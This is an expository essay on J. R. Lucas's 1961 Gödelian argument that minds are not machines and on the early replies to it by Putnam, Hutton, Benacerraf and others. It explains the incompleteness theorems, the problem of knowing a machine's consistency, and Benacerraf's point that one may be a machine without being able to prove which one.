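# Early Replies to Lucas's Gödelian Argument That Minds Are Not Machines

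## What did Lucas claim that Gödel's theorem shows about minds?

Mechanism is the thesis that a human mind, at least in what it can establish in arithmetic, is equivalent to some machine. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that mathematical logic refutes mechanism. Thirty years earlier, Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. Lucas reasoned that a machine amounts to a set of axioms and rules, that a human being can recognise as true the statement the machine cannot prove, and that the human being therefore cannot be that machine.

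According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, others had discussed such an argument before Lucas. Alan Turing considered one in the late 1940s in order to refute it, and Ernest Nagel and James Newman endorsed one in a popular book of 1958. Hilary Putnam published a criticism of this style of argument in 1960. Lucas developed the argument at length and tried to answer objections in advance. His 1961 paper includes a reply to an objection that Putnam had raised with him in conversation. Over the next two decades, C. H. Whiteley, I. J. Good, Paul Benacerraf, David Lewis and Anthony Hutton all replied to Lucas.

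Philosophers since Newton had feared that science would show people to be automata. Lucas believed that disproving mechanism would defeat perhaps the most compelling argument against human freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that it would also refute the computational theory of mind, the view that the mind is a computer.

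### Formal systems and machines

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a mechanical procedure can check whether a given string of symbols is a proof, without regard to what the symbols mean. The theorems of a system are the sentences that have proofs in it. Gödel began *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) by observing that mathematicians had already formalized large parts of their subject, so that proofs could be carried out by "a few mechanical rules".

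Each formal system corresponds to a machine that prints its theorems. "Machine" here means a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Turing described in 1936, with a finite program and as much memory and time as it needs. The program goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each one is a proof in the system, and prints the last line of each proof it finds. It eventually prints every theorem and prints nothing else.

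The correspondence also runs the other way. Take any machine M that prints sentences of arithmetic one after another, and count the step-by-step record of its run, up to the point where it prints a sentence, as a proof of that sentence. Anyone who has M's program can check such a record mechanically. So "M proves S" and "M at some point prints S" come to the same thing, and M's output, Out(M), the set of all sentences it could ever print, is the set of theorems of a formal system. (The results below also assume that M eventually prints whatever follows logically from the sentences it prints.)

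In 1931 it was unclear how widely Gödel's result applied beyond the particular system he had studied, but Turing's analysis of mechanical procedure settled the question. In a 1963 note quoted in Sieg's *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (2020), Gödel credited Turing's work with making possible a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system in general. Lucas needs the result to apply generally because he wants a conclusion about all machines.

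M is consistent if it never yields both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it yields only true sentences. A sound system is always consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods as long as they do not contradict one another. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine yields every sentence.

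### The two incompleteness theorems

If M is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then there is a sentence of arithmetic that M neither proves nor disproves. This is the first incompleteness theorem in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936. The second theorem concerns Con(M), a sentence of arithmetic, built from M's program, that expresses M's consistency. If M is consistent and can carry out slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, M does not prove Con(M). Nobody in the dispute over Lucas questions the mathematics. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) presents proofs of both theorems, carried out wholly within arithmetic, that the proof-checking program Lean has verified.

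It may seem odd that a sentence about numbers could have anything to do with proofs. Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that "x is a proof in M of y" becomes a relation between numbers, definable by addition and multiplication. He then constructed a sentence G(M), the Gödel sentence of M, for which M itself proves the equivalence

G(M) if and only if M does not prove G(M).

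So G(M) is true exactly when M does not prove it. People often paraphrase G(M) as "I am unprovable", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against relying on this paraphrase, because the equivalence guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. Given a specification of M, G(M) can be constructed mechanically. The proof that a consistent M cannot prove G(M) takes four steps.

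1. Suppose that M proves G(M).
2. Then a definite proof exists, and checking it is a finite calculation, which M can carry out. So M also proves "M proves G(M)".
3. By the equivalence, M then proves the negation of G(M).
4. M now proves both G(M) and its negation, so M is inconsistent.

A consistent M therefore does not prove G(M), and since that is exactly the condition under which G(M) is true, G(M) is true. (To show that M does not disprove G(M) either, Gödel needed an assumption a little stronger than consistency; Rosser removed it by using a different sentence. Lucas has no need of this half.)

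Nothing in the four steps goes beyond elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which Gödel's coding turns into reasoning about numbers. M can do that kind of reasoning too. Carried out inside M, the steps give a proof, in M, of

if Con(M), then G(M).

The second theorem follows because if M proved Con(M), it would also prove G(M), which no consistent M does. Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that Con(M) is only one way to express consistency, and a stronger one than the ordinary notion, but the theorem about Con(M) holds either way.

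### An example: Peano arithmetic

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. It has a handful of basic axioms and the principle of induction, which states that if zero has a property, and the number after any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property that PA's language can express, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

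G(PA) is equivalent to the statement that no number is the code of a PA-proof of G(PA). PA proves that 0 is not the code of such a proof, that 1 is not, and so on for each number, but it does not prove the generalisation that no number is.

Adding G(PA) to the axioms of PA gives a system, PA₁, that proves G(PA) in one line. PA₁ is still a formal system, since the checker just has one more axiom on its list. But "x is a proof in PA₁ of y" is a new relation between numbers, so Gödel's construction gives a new sentence, G(PA₁), which PA₁ does not prove. Adding G(PA₁) gives PA₂, which has its own Gödel sentence. Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939, with each system "more complete than the preceding". None of these systems is complete, and neither is any other consistent formal system that extends PA. The machine that corresponds to PA₁ prints G(PA), so G(PA) is not beyond the reach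 of all machines. Gödel's theorem shows only that a consistent machine of this kind cannot print its own Gödel sentence.

Adding the negation of G(PA) to PA instead also gives a consistent system, because a contradiction derived from that negation would amount to a proof of G(PA) in PA, and no such proof exists. But the system is unsound, because its new axiom is false. Lucas describes this case and calls the system unsound, although a few pages earlier he writes that a consistent system proves only truths. This slip doesn't affect his argument, since the four steps above rely only on consistency.

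### The argument of 1961

Put in these terms, Lucas's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A machine is an instance of a formal system: the sentences that M can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If M is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, M cannot produce G(M) as true.
3. We can see that G(M) is true.
4. So a mind can do something that M cannot, and M is not an adequate model of the mind. Since M could have been any machine, no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

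For premise 1, Lucas reasons that a machine has a definite, finite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, the record of any run becomes a formal proof. He even lets the machine make random choices, say by counting the radium atoms that decay in a container, provided that it chooses only among permitted steps, none of which could lead to inconsistency. This notion of a machine is broad, but Lucas limits it by definition. He concedes that engineers might one day build something out of valves and relays so complicated that it gets its Gödel question right, but he would then say that they had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in the relevant sense. His thesis is about how minds operate, and he does not deny that somebody might manufacture one.

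Lucas chose the word "see" in premise 3 deliberately. In *Satan Stultified* (1968), his reply to Benacerraf, he explained that he had avoided any absolute sense of "prove" and had contrasted what the machine's system can prove with what he himself could produce as true. His concern with truth also led him to choose Gödel's theorem over Turing's theorem about the limits of machines, even though Turing's is easier to prove and applies to machines directly. Turing's theorem identifies something that a machine cannot do, but Lucas wrote in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: A Retrospect* (1990) that it is much less obvious that a mind can do it.

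Lucas denies that one machine could simulate every piece of mental behaviour, but not that someone could build a machine to simulate any chosen piece. He compares this to the way every number has a greater one, although no number is greater than all of them. He does not hold that minds are superior to machines, and he expects machines to outdo people at most of arithmetic. He calls the question that defeats the machine niggling, even trivial, but he argues that one difference is enough to show that two things are not the same.

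### The challenge to the mechanist

Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person who outdoes a machine in this way defeats only that machine, not all machines at once. Lucas agrees but denies that this matters. The mechanist holds that some single machine can do everything the mind can do, so Lucas only has to defeat machines one at a time.

Lucas sets the dispute up as a game. The mechanist names a definite machine, and Lucas replies with a sentence that the machine cannot prove and that he can see to be true. If the mechanist names PA, Lucas answers with G(PA). The mechanist may then name PA₁ instead, and Lucas answers with G(PA₁). He answers a machine that adds Gödel sentences to itself by rule in the same way, since the rule is part of its program and the whole machine still has a Gödel sentence. The mechanist wins if he ever names a machine for which Lucas cannot produce such a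 sentence.

In *Satan Stultified* (1968), Lucas called his argument dialectical. He described it as "a schema of disproof for any particular version of mechanism" rather than a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine. The argument starts only once a mechanist has made a specific claim. Lucas says he can answer any mechanist, provided that they come one at a time.

In the retrospect, Lucas separates a "hard negative argument", directed at one mechanist with one machine, from a "hand-waving positive argument" that a reply of the same sort will always be available. Gödel's theorem provides the reply in any single round, once the machine's consistency is granted. To extend the conclusion to every machine, Lucas trusts intelligent people to grasp the pattern and see that it continues.

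### Where the critics pressed

Lucas later took comfort from how little his critics agreed about where he had gone wrong. But most of the early objections concern one of three points in the argument.

Premise 3 depends on M's consistency. Someone who follows Gödel's proof learns that if M is consistent, then G(M) is true, but M can prove that conditional too. To outdo M, Lucas must also be able to say that M is consistent, which M cannot prove if it is consistent. Putnam and Hutton objected to this step. Lucas had anticipated the difficulty and spent several pages of his 1961 paper arguing that a mind is entitled to assert its own consistency.

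Lucas also has to be told the machine's program, because he constructs G(M) from a specification of M. A person who could see only the sentences M produces could not construct it. In the game, the mechanist begins by giving Lucas the specification. Benacerraf asked what happens to the argument if a person is a machine but cannot find out which one.

Another claim is that Lucas can do what no machine does. But for any Gödel sentence Lucas produces, some other machine prints it too, as PA₁ prints G(PA). Benacerraf made this point, and Lucas replied "Of course", adding that the other machine was not the one he was alleged to be. Good and Lewis doubted that his ability to keep answering one machine after another exceeds any ability a machine could have. Whiteley looked for a sentence that Lucas cannot consistently assert, one related to him as G(M) is to M.

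## How could Lucas know that the machine is consistent?

The best-known objection to Lucas's argument is that nobody can know that G(M) is true without knowing that M is consistent. Hilary Putnam published it in "Minds and Machines" (1960), a year before Lucas published the argument. Putnam was answering Nagel and Newman, whose popular book on Gödel ended by suggesting that the brain works by more powerful rules than "currently conceived artificial machines" do. In a review of the book that year, he called their reasoning a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple", as Krajewski (2020) recounts in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*. Lucas had already heard the objection in person. He recalled in *The Gödelian Argument* (1996) that Putnam raised it when Lucas first put the argument to him in a bar in Princeton.

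### Putnam's objection

Lucas and M can both prove that G(M) is true if M is consistent. To conclude G(M), both also need Con(M), the statement that M is consistent. A consistent M cannot prove Con(M), but Putnam saw no reason to think that Lucas could prove it either, especially if M is complicated enough to pass for a human mathematician.

In *Putnam's Review of Gödel's Proof*, Nagel and Newman (1961) defended their book against Putnam, who had also faulted it for misstating Gödel's proof. Krajewski reports that they accused Putnam of assuming "dogmatically" that M could construct any proof of its own consistency that a human being could. But M is supposed to be equivalent to the mind, so it would prove whatever the mind proves. Anyone who wants to refute that hypothesis has to give some reason to think that the mind has a proof that M lacks.

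Putnam claimed in 1960 that Lucas cannot prove that a complicated machine M is consistent, but some simpler systems can be proved consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond what PA can prove. The second incompleteness theorem allows this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it concerns provability within a system and leaves room for a conclusive argument from outside. So Lucas can answer a mechanist who proposes PA as the machine. But he concedes in *Satan Stultified* that there is "no general recipe" for finding such proofs.

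Another claim is that Lucas cannot know that he is consistent. Krajewski derives a version of it from the second theorem and credits the idea to Gödel. Suppose Lucas had a rigorous proof of his own consistency. Some machine with only part of his abilities could carry out the same proof. If Lucas is consistent, then so is any part of him, so this machine would have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent machine can do. Lucas has all the machine's abilities, so he would be inconsistent too. The argument assumes that every rigorous proof can be formalised and that some sentence of arithmetic expresses "Lucas is consistent". Krajewski has doubts about the second assumption.

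Lucas may also be inconsistent. In that case, an inconsistent machine might match him, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what such a machine can prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas's 1961 paper credits Putnam with this suggestion too.

These claims need separate answers because a person could be consistent without being able to know it. He could also be certain of his own consistency without knowing whether a program he is given is consistent.

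### Five steps, one of them invalid

At a discussion at MIT on 7 October 1967, Putnam set out Lucas's argument in five steps, which Lucas printed the following year. With M for the machine, they are:

1. If M is inconsistent, then M is not Lucas.
2. Lucas can see that, if M is consistent, G(M) is true.
3. If M is consistent, then Lucas can see that G(M) is true.
4. If M is consistent, then M cannot produce G(M) as true.
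5. If M is consistent, then M is not Lucas.

Steps 1 and 5 together would show that M is not Lucas, whether or not M is consistent. Putnam objected that step 3 does not follow from step 2. Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket can see that if her number came up, she has won. It does not follow that if her number came up, she can see that she has won, because she may not have checked the result.

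Lucas granted that this attack was strong, and recast the argument as a reductio ad absurdum. Suppose mechanism is true and I am M. Since I am consistent, M is too, so G(M) is true, although M cannot prove it. Lucas admitted that he reached these conclusions "only hypothetically", but thought them uncomfortable enough to put anyone off mechanism.

But deriving a sentence under a supposition is not the same as asserting it. When Lucas drops the supposition "I am M", he is left with "if I am M, then G(M)", which does not commit him to G(M). M can also derive G(M) by supposing its own consistency. If "see" in step 3 includes deriving a sentence under a supposition, then step 3 is true, but step 4 is false because M can "see" G(M) in the same sense. If "see" means "assert outright", then step 4 is true, but nothing supports step 3.

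The reductio rules out that Lucas is M and knows both that he is M and that he is consistent. If all this were true, he could assert G(M) outright, which a consistent M cannot do. But a mechanist can deny that Lucas has one of these pieces of knowledge and still maintain that he is M. Benacerraf would deny that Lucas knows which machine he is, and Putnam's objection leads naturally to denying that Lucas knows he is consistent.

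Lucas had another defence of step 3. Putnam can say "M is consistent, but Lucas cannot see that G(M) is true", but Lucas cannot say this about himself, because once he grants that M is consistent, he can infer G(M). This is correct, but it only restricts what Lucas can say. Similarly, nobody can sincerely say "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though people often don't believe it is raining when it is. Lucas himself called Putnam's argument "fair, put from the third-personal point of view". Mechanism is a thesis about what Lucas is, so it could be true even if Lucas could never coherently assert it.

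### Taking the mechanist's word

When asked where he gets the premise that M is consistent, Lucas answered, "From the mechanist himself." He argued that a mechanist who claims that M is equivalent to Lucas has to accept that M is consistent, because an inconsistent machine could not be equivalent to him. Once the mechanist grants this, Lucas asserts G(M).

Lucas supplied a hard case for this defence in New Foundations, a set theory that the logician W. V. Quine proposed in 1937 and that nobody in 1968 knew to be consistent or inconsistent. Suppose a mechanist had told Lucas that Lucas was the machine that prints the theorems of New Foundations. Lucas would have asked whether the mechanist took the theory to be consistent, the mechanist would have had to say yes, and Lucas would have asserted its Gödel sentence. Neither man would have learned anything about New Foundations. If somebody had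 later derived a contradiction in it, Lucas's assertion would have been false, because the Gödel sentence is true only if the system does not prove it, and an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have since proved that New Foundations is consistent, and the proof checker Lean has verified the difficult part of their proof. The proof assumes ordinary set theory. Any proof that New Foundations is consistent must use something that New Foundations cannot itself prove. Lucas would now have a good answer to this mechanist, but he would be relying on Holmes and Wilshaw's work. The mechanist's concession commits him to G(M), which may be enough for Lucas to win a debate with him, but it is not evidence that M is consistent.

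Lucas also proposed asking the mechanist whether M proves G(M). If it does, M is inconsistent, since no consistent machine proves its own Gödel sentence. If it does not, there is a sentence that M does not prove, so M is consistent and G(M) is true. Both inferences are valid, but the mechanist may not know whether M proves G(M). Lucas said that the mechanist's claim would then "look somewhat suspect", but this bears only on how good the mechanist's grounds are. Someone who had copied Lucas's brain cell by cell might have excellent grounds for thinking that the copy was equivalent to Lucas without knowing whether its program proved its own Gödel sentence.

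There is also no mechanical procedure that can always determine whether a machine is consistent. Krajewski gives a short proof of this point, which he traces to the logician Hao Wang. Suppose that a machine could list all and only the consistent machines. Another machine, D, could then list all their Gödel sentences. Those sentences are all true, so D is consistent, and D's own Gödel sentence is on D's list. But no consistent machine prints its own Gödel sentence. Krajewski concludes that if Lucas requires the mechanist to name only consistent machines, he is crediting his opponent with a power that no machine has, when he was supposed to prove that the mind has such a power.

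According to Krajewski, Lucas replies that he doesn't need a consistency test that works for every machine. He only has to judge the few that somebody seriously proposes as models of a mind. That seems fair for a single round, because mathematicians do know that some systems are consistent. But this knowledge gives him much less reason to expect to win every round.

### Can a rational mind doubt its own consistency?

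In 1961 Lucas had already argued that people are not inconsistent machines even though they contradict themselves. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies". Lucas says that rational agents are selective, and when we notice a contradiction in our beliefs, we give something up. An inconsistent machine would go on affirming both halves of the contradiction, and would also affirm that 2 + 2 = 5.

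But a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, tried to derive arithmetic from axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, but he did not assert that 2 + 2 = 5. An inconsistent machine eventually prints every sentence, but it might not print its first contradiction until long after any human lifetime, and until then its output could look as selective as Lucas's.

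Lucas replied that a rational agent would repair an inconsistency on discovering it, as mathematicians did when they replaced naive set theory with Ernst Zermelo's axioms. He therefore described a thinker's output as a series of formal systems instead of a single one. This is more realistic, but machines can revise their output too. Savelyev (2020) studies machines that mark a sentence with a plus when they assert it and a minus when they withdraw it. If every sentence such a machine settles on is true, one can use its program to construct a true sentence that it never settles on. So a version of Gödel's theorem applies to machines that correct themselves. But to use it against such a machine, Lucas would have to know that every sentence the machine settles on is true, which is a stronger claim than that those sentences are consistent.

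Lucas's final defence was that we have to presume our own consistency. In 1968 he called this "an act of faith", and thought the alternative was "complete mathematical nihilism". Later he compared it to the assumption that the future will be like the past, which we need before we can start thinking at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we might have to assume we are consistent and still be wrong.

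Even if the presumption is reasonable, it doesn't let Lucas conclude Con(M). In a 1994 review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, Putnam accused Lucas of confusing the everyday statement that mathematicians' methods will not lead to contradictions with the very complex mathematical statement about a formalization of those methods. Lucas denied this and said he had argued that the two were connected. They are connected if M is in fact Lucas. But unless he already knows that, he can be confident in his own methods without having any view about Con(M).

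### Hutton's statistics

In *This Gödel Is Killing Me* (1976), Anthony Hutton approached the question through probability. He considered a mind that can accept or reject n independent propositions, and that counts as inconsistent if it holds both a proposition and its negation. The propositions and their negations make 2n sentences, which can form 2^(2n) − 1 non-empty sets of beliefs. A consistent set affirms, denies or omits each proposition, so 3^n − 1 of the non-empty sets are consistent. For n = 2, 8 of the 15 sets are consistent. The consistent share falls quickly as n grows, and for n above 16 more than 99% of the sets are inconsistent.

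If a mind were equally likely to hold any of these sets, it would almost certainly be inconsistent. Hutton calls that assumption "patently false", and without it the count doesn't give the probability that any actual mind is inconsistent. In a rejoinder in the same issue of the journal *Philosophia*, Lucas added that people decide whether to accept a proposition partly by looking at what they already believe. These objections don't affect Hutton's more modest observation that people hold so many beliefs, with so many implications, that nobody could check them all for consistency.

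He then argued that it is irrational to claim to know that one is consistent. Let C be the proposition that I am consistent, L the reasons that Lucas gives for believing this, and F any arguments against it. Hutton takes knowing C to mean that L makes C certain, so that Pr(C | L) = 1. Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(C | L and F) = Pr(C | L) × Pr(F | L and C) / Pr(F | L).

If C is certain given L, adding C to L makes no difference to the probability of F. The fraction is therefore 1, and so is the whole product, which means that no counter-argument could lower my confidence in C. But a rational person has to give evidence its proper weight, so someone who claims to know his own consistency violates a principle that he holds. Hutton concludes that he does not know whether he is consistent, and that Gödel's theorems have no implications for mechanism.

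Lucas rejected the first step. To know something is to have adequate grounds for it, he argued, and those grounds do not have to be infallible. I can know when the next train leaves because I have looked at the timetable, without having ruled out a derailment on the way to the station. Lucas said that he knew that Hutton existed, although the editor of the journal could have persuaded him that the name was a pseudonym. On this view Pr(C | L) can be less than 1 and Hutton's calculation does not get started. (Lucas also doubted that Bayes' theorem applies to a single proposition such as C.)

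Lucas is right about knowledge, but his answer lowers the standard of evidence, and he has to apply the lower standard to the machine as well. Buechner (2020), in *Using Kreisel’s Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, points out that the second theorem rules out only a mathematically certain proof of M's consistency within M. Weaker evidence that M is consistent might persuade a machine as well as a person. Lucas could reply by counting everything he accepts on reasonable grounds as his output, and asking for a machine that matches all of it. But then he would have to be confident that all those fallible beliefs are consistent with one another, which becomes less reasonable as their number grows.

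### Answering every machine

Krajewski proves that anyone who follows a mechanical method for answering machines in Lucas's way will end up inconsistent. Number all the machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and let F(n) be the sentence with which the anti-mechanist answers Mₙ. Krajewski assumes that:

- a computer program could work out F(n) from n, whenever there is an answer;
- every consistent machine gets an answer, whatever happens with the inconsistent ones;
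- if Mₙ is consistent, then F(n) is a sentence that Mₙ does not print.

He does not even require the answers to be true. Suppose the set of all the answers is consistent. A program can compute the answers, so some machine Mₖ prints exactly that set. Mₖ is then consistent, so the anti-mechanist has an answer to it, F(k), which Mₖ does not print. But F(k) is one of the answers, and Mₖ prints all of them. This is a contradiction, so the set of answers must be inconsistent.

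Suppose that the anti-mechanist answers an inconsistent machine M with its Gödel sentence, G(M). M proves everything, so it proves G(M), and elementary arithmetic can verify that a particular number codes that proof. But G(M) implies that no number codes such a proof, so the anti-mechanist has contradicted elementary arithmetic. The theorem shows that no other choice of sentences, and no computable way of screening out inconsistent machines, would avoid this problem.

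None of this shows that Lucas is inconsistent when he answers PA, or any other system that he has good reason to think consistent. Nor does it show that mechanism is true, as Krajewski acknowledges. Lucas would also deny that he follows a program, because he says he improvises, adapting Gödel's argument to each new case. But he would have to answer every consistent machine without ever mistaking an inconsistent one for consistent, and no machine can do that. Krajewski objects that anyone who assumes a mind can do it is already assuming that the mind is not a machine.

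## Could I be a machine without being able to prove which one?

Even if Lucas can prove that he is consistent, he must still show that a particular machine is consistent to outdo it. His own consistency helps only if he can connect it with the machine's program. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas may be unable to do this for the machine he would be if mechanism were true. Benacerraf granted for the sake of argument that Lucas is consistent and rebuilt the case against mechanism as rigorously as he could. His conclusion was weaker than Lucas's, namely that if I am a machine, I may be unable to prove which one I am.

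### A machine called Maud

Benacerraf first accused Lucas of using "prove" in two senses. He imagined a consistent machine called Maud. Gödel's theorem implies that Maud cannot prove G(Maud) from her own axioms by her own rules. But Lucas can't either, because no such proof exists. Perhaps Lucas can give an informal argument for G(Maud) that goes beyond Maud's system. Benacerraf saw nothing in Gödel's work to stop Maud from doing the same, provided that she did not count the argument as a proof. Some people would say that a machine cannot convince itself of anything, but then they don't need Gödel's theorem to refute mechanism.

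Lucas could try to make his sense of "prove" more precise. If he only means that he can derive G(Maud) in some consistent formal system, he can add G(Maud) to Maud's axioms and derive it in one line. But Maud can prove that G(Maud) is a theorem of the enlarged system, so this doesn't distinguish Lucas from Maud. Lucas has to mean that he can also establish the axioms he starts from, which is an absolute sense of "prove" in which only truths are provable. The argument then no longer equivocates, but Benacerraf thought Lucas had given "very little reason" to believe he could prove a Gödel sentence in this sense for every machine.

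Lucas replied that Benacerraf had forgotten that Maud is a machine. Whatever Maud does, including anything that resembles convincing itself, follows from its program. So everything it produces as true, formally or informally, belongs to the output of some formal system, though perhaps not the one its designers intended. This is a good reply, because a consistent M that prints every sentence Maud produces as true, by any means, still does not print G(M). Lucas can therefore avoid the equivocation by comparing the whole output of a machine with the whole output of a mind, but he still has to show that G(M) is in his own output.

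### Benacerraf's reconstruction

Benacerraf wrote his version in the first person, and "I" can stand for anyone. Let S be the set of sentences I can prove in the absolute sense, so every sentence in S is true. Let S* be the set of all sentences that follow logically from S. S* may be larger than S, because some derivations are too long for me to follow. Logic never leads from truths to a falsehood, so S* contains only truths and is consistent. This doesn't yet settle whether a machine could print S*.

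Now suppose that some machine M, whose program I have, meets three conditions:

- (a) I can prove that M contains Peano arithmetic (PA).
- (b) I can prove that everything M proves is in S*.
- (c) S* is contained in Out(M).

In (a) and (b), "I can prove" means that the statement is in S*. Condition (c) represents mechanism, since it implies that M can prove everything I can. Benacerraf's own version of (a) asks only for a weaker system called Q, which has no principle of induction. PA is more convenient because the second incompleteness theorem applies to it in its standard form. The contradiction takes six steps:

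1. I have just proved that S* is consistent, so "S* is consistent" is in S*.
2. Any part of a consistent set is consistent. So S* also contains the statement that every machine whose output lies within S* is consistent.
3. By (b), S* contains the statement that M's output lies within S*. By step 2, it then contains "M is consistent".
4. By (a), S* contains the statement that M includes arithmetic. Benacerraf uses this to replace "M is consistent" with Con(M), the arithmetical sentence built from M's program. So Con(M) is in S*.
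5. By (c), everything in S* is in Out(M), so M proves Con(M).
6. Whatever I can prove is true, so by (a) M really does contain PA. By the second theorem, M is inconsistent. By (b), everything M proves is in S*, so S* is inconsistent too, although it contains only truths.

Steps 3 and 4 require that I can prove that M's output lies within S* and that M contains arithmetic, not just that both are true. Benacerraf complained that Lucas had overlooked this difference. There may be a formal system whose theorems Lucas can all prove, even if he cannot prove that such a system exists.

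Benacerraf also noticed that (c) could be true even if I am not a machine. S* might be the output of a machine while S, the part of it that I can prove, is so irregular that no machine prints exactly S. I would then differ from every machine by proving less than some of them do. Benacerraf doubted that this would be "much of a solace" to Lucas, who wanted to show that minds can prove more.

### What the contradiction rules out

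The three conditions cannot all hold. Lucas concludes that (c) is false, but a mechanist can keep (c) and deny that I can prove (a) or (b). Benacerraf concludes that if a machine can prove everything in S*, I cannot prove both that the machine contains arithmetic and that I can prove everything it can. I may still be that machine. He wrote that, setting aside doubts about (a), if I am a machine, my nature prevents me from obeying the injunction to know myself.

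I could be M and prove my own consistency without being able to prove Con(M), because I prove my consistency under the description "everything that follows from what I can prove", while Con(M) describes the same set of sentences through a program. Similarly, someone can know that whoever wrote an anonymous letter can write, without knowing that Ada can write, even if Ada wrote the letter.

Benacerraf explained why the program matters by imagining that Lucas has a sealed box that prints sentences of arithmetic. Lucas may know that the box contains a machine and that, if the machine is consistent, there is a true sentence it will never print. But he can't construct that sentence without the program, and he may have no way to work out the program from the output. Any finite sample of output fits infinitely many programs that go on to print different things. The problem is worse if the machine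 is Lucas himself, since he may have no way of discovering his own program.

Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, adds a result from computability theory. Even if some machine prints exactly what an idealised mind can know, no mechanical procedure can decide for every program whether it has that output.

Short versions of Lucas's argument often hide this problem. Schwarz opens *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* with one: if my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, then there is a Gödel sentence for everything that follows from what I accept. By going through Gödel's reasoning, I can see that this sentence is true, so I accept it, which is a contradiction. But I have supposed only that such a machine exists. I need the machine's program to go through Gödel's reasoning about a particular sentence, and I need to know that the machine is consistent before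 I can conclude that the sentence is true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Benacerraf's objection as the claim that my program may be so complicated that I could never construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered in 1996 that other mathematicians and computers could help him. Benacerraf did suggest that my program might be too complex for me to ascertain, but complexity does not appear in the six steps. Once I have a program, constructing its Gödel sentence is routine, and a computer could help. If I am M and (a) holds, I can't prove (b), even if M's program fits on a page.

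### Proof and evidence

In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, Shapiro (2006) points out that if a suitably idealised version of me is a certain Turing machine, I cannot prove this with mathematical certainty, but I might have very good inductive evidence for it. For example, scientists might study my brain, write a program that reproduces how it does arithmetic, and find that the program agrees with me in every case they test. Even excellent evidence of this kind would not prove that I can prove everything the program will ever print, so it would not put Con(M) into S, and the contradiction would not arise.

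Gödel had made essentially the same point in a 1951 lecture, which Koellner (2018) quotes at length in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Gödel allowed that a finite rule might produce all the axioms evident to us. But he said we could then never know "with mathematical certainty" that everything the rule produces is correct.

Benacerraf reported that one person, on hearing his result explained, concluded that "Psychology as we know it is therefore impossible". The worry was that the result also limits what I can prove about other machines. If somebody gave me another machine with my program, and I could read the program, I could not prove both (a) and (b) of that machine, even if I never suspected that it was a copy of me. Benacerraf declined to take sides. But psychologists don't usually prove their theories with mathematical certainty, so even without such a proof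 they could have good reason to believe that a certain program describes how people reason.

### Is an unspecified machine an empty thesis?

Lucas thought that Benacerraf had saved mechanism by removing its content. Benacerraf's mechanist tells me that I am a machine, and when I ask which machine, he answers that it is the one I am. Lucas objected that this told him only that he was himself, which he already knew. He thought that mechanism could worry us only if somebody could, at least in principle, know our programs and use them to predict everything we do.

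This is a fair complaint about mechanism as a scientific theory, since a mechanist who never describes a program has explained very little. But the claim that I am some machine or other still has content, and Lucas himself considers it definite enough to be false. The claim implies that a finite program could print every truth of arithmetic that I could ever prove. As Gödel argued, it also implies that I could never solve some problems of arithmetic by any proof.

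Benacerraf's conclusion also doesn't prevent others from knowing my program. It applies to me and to anyone else with the same output, but a being who could prove more might be able to establish that my program contains arithmetic and prints only truths. For example, *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) describes systems of idealised knowing machines, ranked so that each one knows the exact programs of those below it and knows that those machines are truthful. So my program could be knowable in principle, as Lucas requires, even if I can't prove that it is mine.

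### The charge of omega-inconsistency

Lucas also called the mechanist's position logically untenable. A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a certain property but also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks it. For example, adding the negation of G(PA) to PA produces a theory that is consistent but unsound. This theory proves that some number is the code of a PA-proof of G(PA), but also proves of each particular number that it is not such a code. No omega-inconsistent theory can be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

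Programs can be numbered, so the mechanist holds that some number corresponds to Lucas's program. Lucas claimed that for each particular number he has an argument, different in each case, that the program with that number is not his. If he does, the mechanist has to accept all of these arguments while insisting that some program is Lucas's, which is omega-inconsistent.

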